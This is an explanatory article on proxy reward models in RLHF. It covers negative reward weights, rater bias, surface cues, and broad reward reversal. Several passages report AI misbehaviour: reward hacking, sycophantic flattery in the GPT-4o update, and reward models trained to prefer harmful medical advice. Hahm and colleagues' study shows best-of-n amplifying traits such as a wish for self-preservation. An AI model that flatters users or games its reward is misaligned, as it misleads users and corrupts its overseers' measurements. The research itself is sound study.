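# Severely misaligned proxy reward models and the case for negative reward weights

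## What is a proxy reward model, and what does the weight on it do?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for better answers. Developers of large language models use these scores because human judgement is slow and expensive, while a reward model can score as many answers as training requires. The score is a proxy, meaning a computable stand-in for what people want. Training a language model to get high scores improves it only to the extent that the score matches what people want. Where the two disagree badly, a developer can give the score less weight, ignore it, or give it a negative weight so that a high score counts against an answer.

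The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

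### From pairs of answers to a score

Most reward models learn from comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two summaries than to decide whether one deserves a 6 or a 7. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. They took a language model that could already summarise, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained the model to predict which summary the labeller had picked.

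What turns comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden strength, and that one answer beats another with probability equal to its share of their combined strength. If the strength of answer y is e^r(y), then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^r(y₁) / (e^r(y₁) + e^r(y₂)) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point wins 73% of comparisons and a lead of 3 points wins 95%. To fit the scores, training minimises

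loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

over all the labelled pairs. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points the loss is 0.13; if it trails by 2 the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores hard in the other direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

Only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no predicted preference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that it does not change the best policy under the objective below either. A score of −3 therefore means little without the scores of other answers to the same prompt, and the zero point can be set for convenience. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

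A reward model trained on real human choices is still called a proxy, partly because the Bradley–Terry formula is, in Lambert's words, "not a law of nature". *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no single score can reproduce their choices. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* adds that preferences drift during labelling and depend on framing. The labels are also noisy. Stiennon and colleagues closely trained their labellers to compare summaries, but the labellers agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A reward model that fitted such data perfectly would still have learned only which summaries these labellers picked in these comparisons, not what makes a summary good.

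The intended objective is called the gold reward, g. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the true and often hidden quality of an answer, in contrast to the computable proxy. Researchers need something they can measure in experiments, so they use a trusted substitute. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human, had it label pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxies on those labels. This let them measure the gap between proxy and gold exactly, although their "gold" standard was itself a model.

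A proxy doesn't have to come from Bradley–Terry fitting. Developers also train against language models prompted to act as judges and against automated benchmarks (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026, *How to post-train on a surrogate*). The mathematics of the weight is the same for any score.

### The weight and the tilted distribution

Fix a prompt. The reference policy p is the model's distribution over answers before the proxy has had any influence. The task is to choose a new distribution π that

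maximises β·E_π[r] − KL(π‖p).

E_π[r] is the average proxy reward of answers from π. KL(π‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/p) over the same answers. It is zero when π equals p and grows as π moves away from p. Stiennon and colleagues argued that penalising this divergence discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps answers close to those the reward model was trained on. The reward weight β sets how much the average reward counts relative to the divergence.

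The solution takes a few lines, following the derivation of Rafailov and colleagues. Put both terms under one average:

β·E_π[r] − KL(π‖p) = −E_π[log(π / (p·exp(βr)))].

The quantity p·exp(βr) is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all answers, and let π_β = p·exp(βr)/Z. Since Z does not depend on π, the objective becomes

log Z − KL(π‖π_β).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The maximum is therefore at π = π_β, the reference policy tilted by exp(βr). This argument does not depend on the sign of β. It only requires Z to be finite, which is always true for a finite set of answers with finite scores.

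*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with p as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. In this interpretation, a high score is evidence against an answer when the weight is negative.

β multiplies the reward here, but many papers attach it to the KL term instead and maximise E[r] − β·KL. Their β is one divided by the β used here, so the default of 0.1 in Rafailov and colleagues corresponds to a reward weight of 10.

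Suppose the model answers a prompt with A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, and the proxy scores A at 1 and B at 0. With β = 2, A's probability is multiplied by e², giving 0.4·e² ≈ 2.96, while B's stays at 0.6. After normalising, A's probability is 83%.

| Reward weight β | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL from p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 17% | 0.39 |
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 0 |
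| −2 | 8% | 92% | 0.26 |

At β = 0 the proxy has no effect, so the result is the reference policy. Whether the move to 83% is an improvement depends on the gold reward, which the calculation doesn't use. If A is the correct answer, the three weights give a correct answer 83%, 40% and 8% of the time. If B is correct, the figures are 17%, 60% and 92%.

The same arithmetic is simpler in log-odds. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) gives the new log-odds of two answers as the old log-odds plus the weight β times the gap in their scores. A starts at log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, so it becomes more likely than B once β passes 0.41. An answer that starts out a thousand times less likely than another becomes equally likely only when β times the gap reaches about 6.9, so a steady increase in the weight can produce what looks like a sudden change in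 behaviour.

In this formula, a weight of 2 on r is the same as a weight of 1 on 2r, so the size of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. Similarly, a weight of −2 on r is the same as a weight of 2 on −r, so giving a proxy a negative weight is equivalent to negating its output and giving it a positive weight of the same size.

### Approximating the tilt without training

Nobody can draw answers directly from π_β, because finding the probability of even the next word fragment requires summing p·exp(βr) over every possible continuation. Khalaf and colleagues point out that the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Reinforcement learning approximates π_β by changing the model's parameters, while sampling methods choose among the unchanged model's answers.

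Best-of-n is the simplest of these. It draws n answers from p, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. In the example above, best-of-4 returns A unless all four draws are B, so A's probability is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87%. A larger n optimises the proxy more strongly, and past some point the gold reward may start to fall (over-optimisation). Gao and colleagues took the KL divergence from p to be log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and about 10 for the 60,000 samples of their largest test. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) cites later proofs that this formula is an upper bound. In the two-answer example, the true divergence for n = 4 is 0.48.

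Best-of-n has only one setting, n, which must be a whole number, and its output need not follow a tilted distribution. Verdun and colleagues give a case with three answers, of probability 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, in which best-of-n gets a worse trade-off between score and drift than the tilted distributions do until n reaches about 50. Their remedy, soft best-of-n, also draws n answers, but picks answer i, with score r_i, with probability proportional to exp(βr_i). At β = 0 all n draws are equally likely to be picked, so the result is a plain sample from p. As β grows without limit, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) treats soft best-of-n as a form of importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to approximate another.

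For scores between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the true tilt and soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(β/2)/n. With β = 2 and 100 samples, the bound is 0.014. With β = 10, it is about 5,500/n, which is uninformative unless n is many thousands. They state the result for positive weights, but it also holds for negative ones, because a weight of −2 on r tilts p exactly as a weight of 2 on 1 − r does, and 1 − r also lies between 0 and 1. With β = −2, soft best-of-n favours the low-scoring samples.

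### What a negative weight is not

A penalty for a bad answer is a negative reward value, and it discourages bad answers when the weight on the reward is positive. Lambert describes some reward models that grade reasoning step by step, with −1 for a wrong step, 0 for a neutral one and +1 for a correct one. In a toy model from Dandapanthula and colleagues, good outputs have a true reward of 0 and bad outputs −1. If the reference policy produces bad outputs 10% of the time, a weight of 2 on that reward cuts them to 1.5%, while a weight of −2 raises them to 45%.

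A negative KL coefficient is easier to mistake for a negative reward weight, because the algebra looks the same. But a negative reward weight reverses the proxy and keeps the pull towards the reference policy p, whereas a negative KL coefficient rewards both a high proxy score and distance from p. Take the other convention, E[r] − λ·KL(π‖p), and set λ = −0.5, so that β = 1/λ = −2. By an identity in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this objective equals λ times (log Z minus the divergence from the tilted distribution). Because λ is negative, the tilted distribution for β = −2 minimizes the objective. The maximum puts all the probability on one answer. In the two-answer example that answer is A, whereas a reward weight of −2 gives A 8%.

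Training on bad examples also differs from giving a reward model a negative weight. Direct preference optimisation (Rafailov et al.) trains the language model directly on labelled pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Each update raises the likelihood of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The model therefore learns from bad answers, but the method assumes the labels are correct. The counterpart of a negative weight would be to swap "chosen" and "rejected" in every pair.

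### Severely misaligned proxies

The phrase "severely misaligned with the ideal reward" comes from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026), which allows β ≤ 0 for proxies that may fit that description but sets no threshold. A workable definition is that a proxy is severely misaligned if, on the answers the reference policy actually produces, its scores are no use for predicting the gold reward or tend to fall as the gold reward rises. The definition uses those answers because they are what the weight acts on. In statistical terms, the covariance between r and g under p is close to zero or negative, and if it is negative, the proxy is anti-aligned. The comparison has to be among answers to the same prompt, because a Bradley–Terry score includes an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and pooling prompts would mix those constants into the result.

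Most research on reward hacking studies a different failure from severely misaligned proxies. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. They say hacking occurs when optimisation breaks that correlation and leaves the policy worse than it began. This definition excludes severely misaligned proxies, such as one equal to the true reward with its sign flipped, which they consider but set aside because it was never a good proxy.

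A small average error does not rule out severe misalignment. In the toy model of Dandapanthula and colleagues, the surrogate scores bad outputs above good ones. Suppose bad outputs make up 1% of what the reference policy produces, the surrogate gives them 1 where the true reward is −1, and both rewards give good outputs 0. The mean squared error is only 0.04, but the correlation between the two rewards is exactly −1, and a weight of 4.6 on the surrogate makes bad outputs as common as good ones.

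## How does a reward learned from human preferences come to differ from what people want?

A reward model's score can differ from what people want because error can enter at each step of building it. Someone decides what to measure, raters judge answers by that standard, and a model generalises from their judgements. The raters see only a limited set of answers, often written by the same language model that will later train on the score. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind averages out random errors, but the reward model then learns any systematic bias more precisely.

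### Measuring the wrong thing

A designer can misspecify a reward before anyone collects data. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts these mistakes into three groups. Misweighting means that the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong weights. For example, a traffic reward might count commute time but penalise acceleration, and therefore carbon emissions, too little. An ontological error means that the proxy uses a different quantity from the intended one, such as average speed instead of average commute time. A scope error means that the proxy measures the quantity in too few places, as when a city monitors speeds only on highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

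Pan and his co-authors built nine such proxies across four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents on each proxy and then computed the true reward. Five of the proxies led to policies with low true reward. In one traffic task, the agent controls cars merging onto a highway. The goal is a short average commute, but the proxy is high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp so that the cars on the highway, which were far more numerous, never had to brake. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

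Average speed and average commute time can rise together. Suppose 20 cars each have a kilometre to travel. If they all merge and drive at 8 metres per second, the average speed is 8 metres per second and the average commute is 125 seconds. If one car waits on the ramp for an hour while the other 19 drive at 10 metres per second, the average speed during the wait is 9.5 metres per second, but the average commute is 280 seconds.

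This was the only task in which Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between proxy and true reward. Most of the other proxies correlated positively with the true reward, including some that led to bad policies. A wrong objective can be harmless. An Atari agent rewarded for staying alive while shooting as little as possible also scored more points, because its plane passed more checkpoints.

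More data would not have helped with any of these proxies, since they were exact formulas with no sampling error. When the reward comes from human raters, the question they answer can introduce the same kind of error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may answer consistently, so asking them again won't reveal the difference. Hiring more raters makes the average more precise, but it still combines answers to different questions.

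### Mistakes by raters

Raters who understand the question still make mistakes. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports over 20% noise in the preference labels of many real datasets. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to check the labels in two public datasets. The model disagreed with 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and with 20% of those in a set of Reddit summaries. The model could be wrong, although training on its corrected labels gave somewhat better language models. Unclear instructions explain some disagreement. After *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that also handle images, improved its instructions, expert annotators agreed unanimously on whether an answer was correct 75% of the time, up from 61%.

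Purely random mistakes do less damage than these rates suggest. Suppose a careful rater would pick answer y₁ over y₂ with probability P, and that carelessness reverses the choice with probability ε. The observed probability is then

P′ = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

As long as ε is below one half, P′ exceeds one half exactly when P does. For example, if P = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, P′ is 0.74, and the gap between the two Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05. With enough comparisons, the better answer still scores higher despite this random error, and a larger reward weight can make up for the smaller gap.

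That argument fails if the mistakes are biased in one direction, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that some are. They studied two datasets in which the same person had rated identical or very similar items. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0 for harm, although the requests differed only in wording. On pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

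Such swings would cancel out if they were symmetrical, but the less consistent raters also judged content to be less harmful, by 13 points on average. Dropping them reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This evidence is limited, because the 16.7% figure comes from only three pairs of prompts and the consistent raters are not necessarily right. Still, if inconsistency and leniency go together, adding raters from the same pool will not cancel the effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work may distort labels systematically.

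### Approval in place of accuracy

One systematic bias that a learned reward can pick up is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when raters' choices put this bias into the reward. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they pair each answer that agrees with the belief with each answer that corrects it, then average the log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer over all pairs. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, the learned reward scores agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones exactly when this average is positive.

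A slight bias among raters towards answers that agree with the user can have a large effect on the trained policy. If raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time, the reward model scores it log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. Suppose the reference policy agrees with the user in 20% of its answers, and that all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another. A reward weight of 10, equivalent to the default in direct preference optimisation, multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the trained policy agrees 94% of the time. Collecting more comparisons would make the estimate of 0.41 more accurate but would not remove the bias.

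Because the criterion averages log-odds, a strong preference in a few pairs can outweigh a weak preference in most of them. Suppose raters favour agreement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but pick it only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the agreeing answer is plainly dangerous. The average log-odds of picking agreement is then about −0.09, so the learned reward is higher for correction.

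Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with a user who is wrong. They took factual questions and added an incorrect suggestion from the user. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with the reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling chose sycophantic answers more often as n grew, and on the others it chose them less often.

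The best-documented commercial case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that the update's changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

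Adding a signal can change which answer the combined reward favors, even if the existing signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores it 2 points below. The frank answer leads by 0.4 points if the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but trails by 0.2 if they are 0.6 and 0.4. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's account gives no weights. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and lists other possible contributors, including changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations.

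Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was a weak check because, like the thumbs signal, it largely measured whether people liked the answers. More clicks would have measured approval more precisely without showing whether the answers were good for users.

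Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to favour the answer that confirms it. Thumbs-up ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt, but too many things changed at once in the GPT-4o episode to show whether the conjecture is right.

### Surface cues

Even when raters choose well, their labels don't record the reasons for their choices. A reward model learns from whatever distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones, including length and formatting.

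A reward model needs very little data to learn such a cue. For *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues started with 71,600 comparisons, removed those containing the format under study and trained a reward model on the rest. They tested it on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that one used a list. The list version won 51% of the time, about as expected from an unbiased model. They then added comparisons to the training data in which the answer with a list was always preferred. When these made up 0.7% of the data, or roughly 500 pairs, the list version won 77.5% of the time. With only 0.14%, about 100 pairs, it won 71.5% of the time. For bold text, 0.7% raised the win rate from 57.5% to 88%. So few examples were probably enough because the filtering had removed every example that could have counted against the format.

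Ordinary preference data contain biases similar to the one the researchers planted. Zhang and colleagues found that both people and GPT-4 tended to choose longer answers with more bold text and lists, and that GPT-4's preference was stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which people did not, so replacing human raters with a language model can introduce new biases.

A reward model's preference for lists is an error only if people don't share it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of reward models and people on five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, and ideally they differed only in the chosen feature. Three people judged each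 of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data.

On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. The pairs were built to isolate features that might mislead the models, so this figure isn't their error rate on ordinary answers. Disagreement also varied widely between features. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. For list structure they mostly agreed, because people liked the lists too.

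The training data partly explain the difference. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used list structure, they chose it 65.5% of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon may come with qualities that raters want, such as expertise. People liked jargon less once the rewriting had separated it from the rest of the answer, but the reward models still scored it highly.

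More comparisons of the same kind would contain the same association, but comparisons that break it can help. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it and trained the reward models further on the resulting pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall, and by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. But it rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattering agreement and from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure. The models had not favoured these two features too much to begin with, and the extra training overcorrected them.

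Deleting the affected data works less well. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists, they lost 57% of their data and got a weaker reward model. They had more success training a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and penalising any correlation between the quality score and the format. This reduced the win rate of bold text from 89% to 50.5% and that of lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. The method requires someone to name the cue in advance. Zhang and colleagues also tested a reward model that other researchers had retrained to remove different biases, and found that the retraining had raised the win rate of lists from 68.5% to 84%.

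### Answers with too few comparisons

Chance affects an answer's learned score most when raters have rarely compared that answer with others. Suppose a poor answer appears in only one comparison and happens to win. The training loss for that comparison keeps falling as the answer's lead over its rival grows, so the best fit is an infinite lead, and only the limits of the model and its training hold the score down. If the answer's true score is 1 point below its rival's, it would win about 27 of 100 comparisons, and fitting all 100 would give a lead close to −1.

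*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) distinguishes two types of reward hacking that can occur when an answer has few comparisons. In Type I, a poor answer looks better than it is, and training moves the policy towards it. In Type II, a good answer looks worse than it is, and training moves a sound policy away from it.

They prove that both can happen in problems with just three possible answers and true rewards between 0 and 1. In their Type I example, more than half of the data cover the best answer, but direct preference optimisation and several related methods still end up with a true reward more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy, with a probability of at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10%. In their Type II example, the starting policy is already the best available, and training lowers its true reward by more than 0.1 with at least the same probability.

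A simple case gives the same 10%. Suppose a dataset has N comparisons and the poor answer appears in each with probability 1/N. It then appears exactly once with probability at least 1/e, or 37%. If its true reward is 1 point below the other answer's, it wins that comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. The chance that it appears exactly once and wins is therefore at least about 10%, however large N is, because the answer becomes rarer as the dataset grows.

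If an answer makes up a fixed share of the comparisons, more data will eventually correct its score. But a prompt has so many possible answers that most never appear in the data. More comparisons therefore do little unless developers direct them at answers that the policy might plausibly give but the data barely covers, instead of at the same typical answers.

A penalty on KL divergence does not solve the problem, because it does not depend on how many comparisons an answer has had. If the reference policy gives three answers with equal probability, moving all the probability to the worst one produces a divergence of only log 3, or about 1.1. Rashidinejad and Tian instead adjust the labels during training, so that pairs with few comparisons have little effect and the model stays close to its initial preference between the two answers. Combined with a more cautious training objective, this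 beat direct preference optimisation by up to 13 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. A win rate can't show how much of that gain came from ignoring lucky comparisons.

The examples assume that the answers being compared need not come from the policy being trained, and they often don't when developers reuse public datasets. Having raters compare the policy's own answers gives better coverage of what it produces, but it also lets the policy influence its own reward.

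### When the policy writes the answers

If a model's good answers happen to share an irrelevant trait, raters who prefer those answers to bad ones also give the reward model training data that favors the trait. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) created an extreme case by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter language model. When a prompt contained "can you", the model gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers kept the best and worst answers as a training pair. In 41.21% of pairs only the chosen answer mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. When people did the labelling, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

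Between two answers with otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on its rankings scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such pairs. On this trait, the reward model had learned the opposite of its rater's preference from individually sensible labels.

Optimisation then raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100% under both direct preference optimisation and PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and from 20% to 60% under best-of-n at n = 16. The answers' win rate against the original model's also rose, so a developer watching only that number would have seen steady improvement. Best-of-n had the same kind of effect when the trait was praise for a brand, a sexist claim or a wish for self-preservation. The mechanism doesn't require intent, although the word "tampering" suggests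 it.

The reward model's error explains only part of this. Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-n test with four independent reward models that favored answers without the word. Its frequency still rose, because the reward models correctly picked the better answers in each batch, and those contained the word. To isolate the effect of the faulty reward, the researchers trained reward models on contaminated comparisons for two ordinary language models whose use of the word was unrelated to answer quality. Under PPO, the word's frequency rose from 10% to 21.4% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. These increases are real but much smaller than the jump to 100%.

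More answers from the same policy would carry the same trait. The researchers also tried repeated rounds in which raters compared the optimised policy's new answers. The second and third rounds made little difference. By the fifth, almost every new answer contained the word, so the new pairs no longer added to its reward. The word was spreading much more slowly, but the answers were also improving more slowly. When the researchers built a version of the model whose answers were equally good with and without the word, best-of-n did not amplify the word. As with jargon and vagueness, the useful data are comparisons in which the trait and the quality vary separately.

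Hahm and colleagues built the link between trait and quality themselves, and they leave open whether normal training produces such a link. Even when the answers with "AI" were only slightly better, best-of-16 raised the word's frequency from 11% to 33.2%. In another test, they mixed contaminated pairs into ordinary preference data, and best-of-n began to amplify the word once those pairs made up 5% of the data.

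## Can a reward model prefer the worse answer, and would tests reveal it?

A reward model can score the worse answer higher more often than not. Many public reward models do this when the worse answer is longer or better formatted, although they rank most other answers correctly. Reversal across many subjects is rarer, and researchers produced the clearest case on purpose. Tests catch either failure only if they include the comparisons the model gets wrong, and even then an average score can hide the failure.

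### When style conflicts with correctness

A bias towards length or formatting does little damage when the better answer also looks better. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* to test cases where it doesn't. Each item pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, usually from the same language model so that a reward model cannot succeed by recognising the stronger model. For maths and code, they sampled many answers and kept one that was right and one that was wrong. For chat, they inserted factual errors into correct answers. They then wrote every answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in three "hard" comparisons, the correct answer has it in three "easy" ones, and the styles match in the other three.

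One example shows how small the reward for correctness can be. A reward model gave 4.48 to a sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it wrong. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66.

The model with the best average in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, got 89.0% of easy comparisons right but only 46.6% of hard ones, where guessing would get 50%. It scored 28.4% on hard maths comparisons and 30.7% on hard code comparisons. Thirteen of the 20 leading models scored below 50% on hard comparisons.

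A model that is right on 28.4% of hard maths comparisons would be right on 71.6% of them if the sign of its scores were flipped. But flipping the sign everywhere would cut its accuracy on easy comparisons from 89% to 11%. The model was right on 70.1% of all comparisons, so its scores were still useful as a whole.

High accuracy on the hard setting can also come from the opposite bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested an existing correction that estimates how much of each reward score is due to length and subtracts it. For one reward model, this raised hard accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered easy accuracy from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so the correction only changed which comparisons the model got wrong.

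Some newer models do better without such a trade. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a family of reward models on 26 million curated comparisons. Their 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3 reached 70.1% on the hard setting and 82.6% on average. Size alone doesn't guarantee such results. Shinoda and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter model that led RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark for reward models, with 96.6%, but scored 52.4% on hard comparisons.

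In September 2026, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, reported hard accuracies between 44.6% and 60.0% for five public reward models, with a mean of 52.5%. That mean looks like guessing, but it combines very different results:

| Domain | Mean hard accuracy | Range over five models |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 26.1% | 16.5–32.6% |
| Code | 32.4% | 24.0–55.3% |
| Maths | 40.9% | 25.7–66.8% |
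| Safety | 84.7% | 76.7–93.7% |

The overall figure weights each domain by its number of items, and the test has 441 safety items but only 129 chat items. If the four domains counted equally, the mean would be 46.0%, and four of the five models would score below 50%. Four of the models come from work published in 2024. The fifth, a small member of the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, had the best overall score but got only 31.5% on chat. Liu, Miao and colleagues then edited the last layer of each model so that its scores depended less on features such as length, formatting and confidence. Mean accuracy on chat rose to 44.8%, still below chance.

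RM-Bench's answers are artificial, so the same researchers also collected 1,000 pairs of ordinary chatbot answers in which people had preferred the shorter answer. The longer answer in each pair was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The five models agreed with people on 32.8% of these pairs. Part of the disagreement may come from how the pairs were selected. People usually like longer answers, so votes for the shorter one probably include a larger share of careless votes, and a reward model that disagrees with a careless vote counts as wrong. The figure also doesn't measure how often such pairs occur.

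A reward model can fail these comparisons without being harmful overall. RM-Mistral-7B had the worst chat result, at 16.5%, and Liu, Miao and colleagues used it to train two small language models by reinforcement learning. Another language model judged the quality of their answers before and after training, and its ratings rose slightly, from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10 for one model and from 3.85 to 4.02 for the other. The judge also found more unnecessary verbosity in both models' answers after training. The reward had pushed the models towards padding, but enough of its other preferences were sound that the answers didn't get worse on balance.

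### A broad reversal from 1,000 examples

Broad reversal means that the model prefers worse answers on many subjects, even when style doesn't explain the preference. Earlier research had found that language models trained on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can start behaving badly on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, asked whether the same happens to reward models. They produced broad reversal in two leading open reward models, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 based on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

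They trained each model further on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single domain, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer labelled as the better one. One pair responds to a parent who asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. The sound answer says that a medical professional must see the child that day. The harmful one says there is usually no need to hurry to an emergency department.

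The pairs were designed to make it hard for the model to learn anything but harm. The two answers in each pair were similar in length and amount of hedging. The questions stated no belief or plan, so the model could not favour an answer for agreeing with the user. Half the harmful answers recommended a dangerous action and half discouraged a necessary one, so a general preference for action or caution would not fit the labels. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the same models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled better.

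The test used 799 new pairs from eight domains, written by a different language model from the one that wrote the training data. The Llama-based model gave these results:

| Training | Harmful answer scored higher | Average lead of harmful answer | Angle of sound answers | Angle of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0% | −37.1 | 77.9° | 92.8° |
| Politeness (control) | 9.5% | −3.0 | 89.9° | 91.1° |
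| Harmful medical advice | 87.6% | +2.6 | 90.0° | 89.0° |
| Harmful financial advice | 97.6% | +3.6 | 90.3° | 88.9° |

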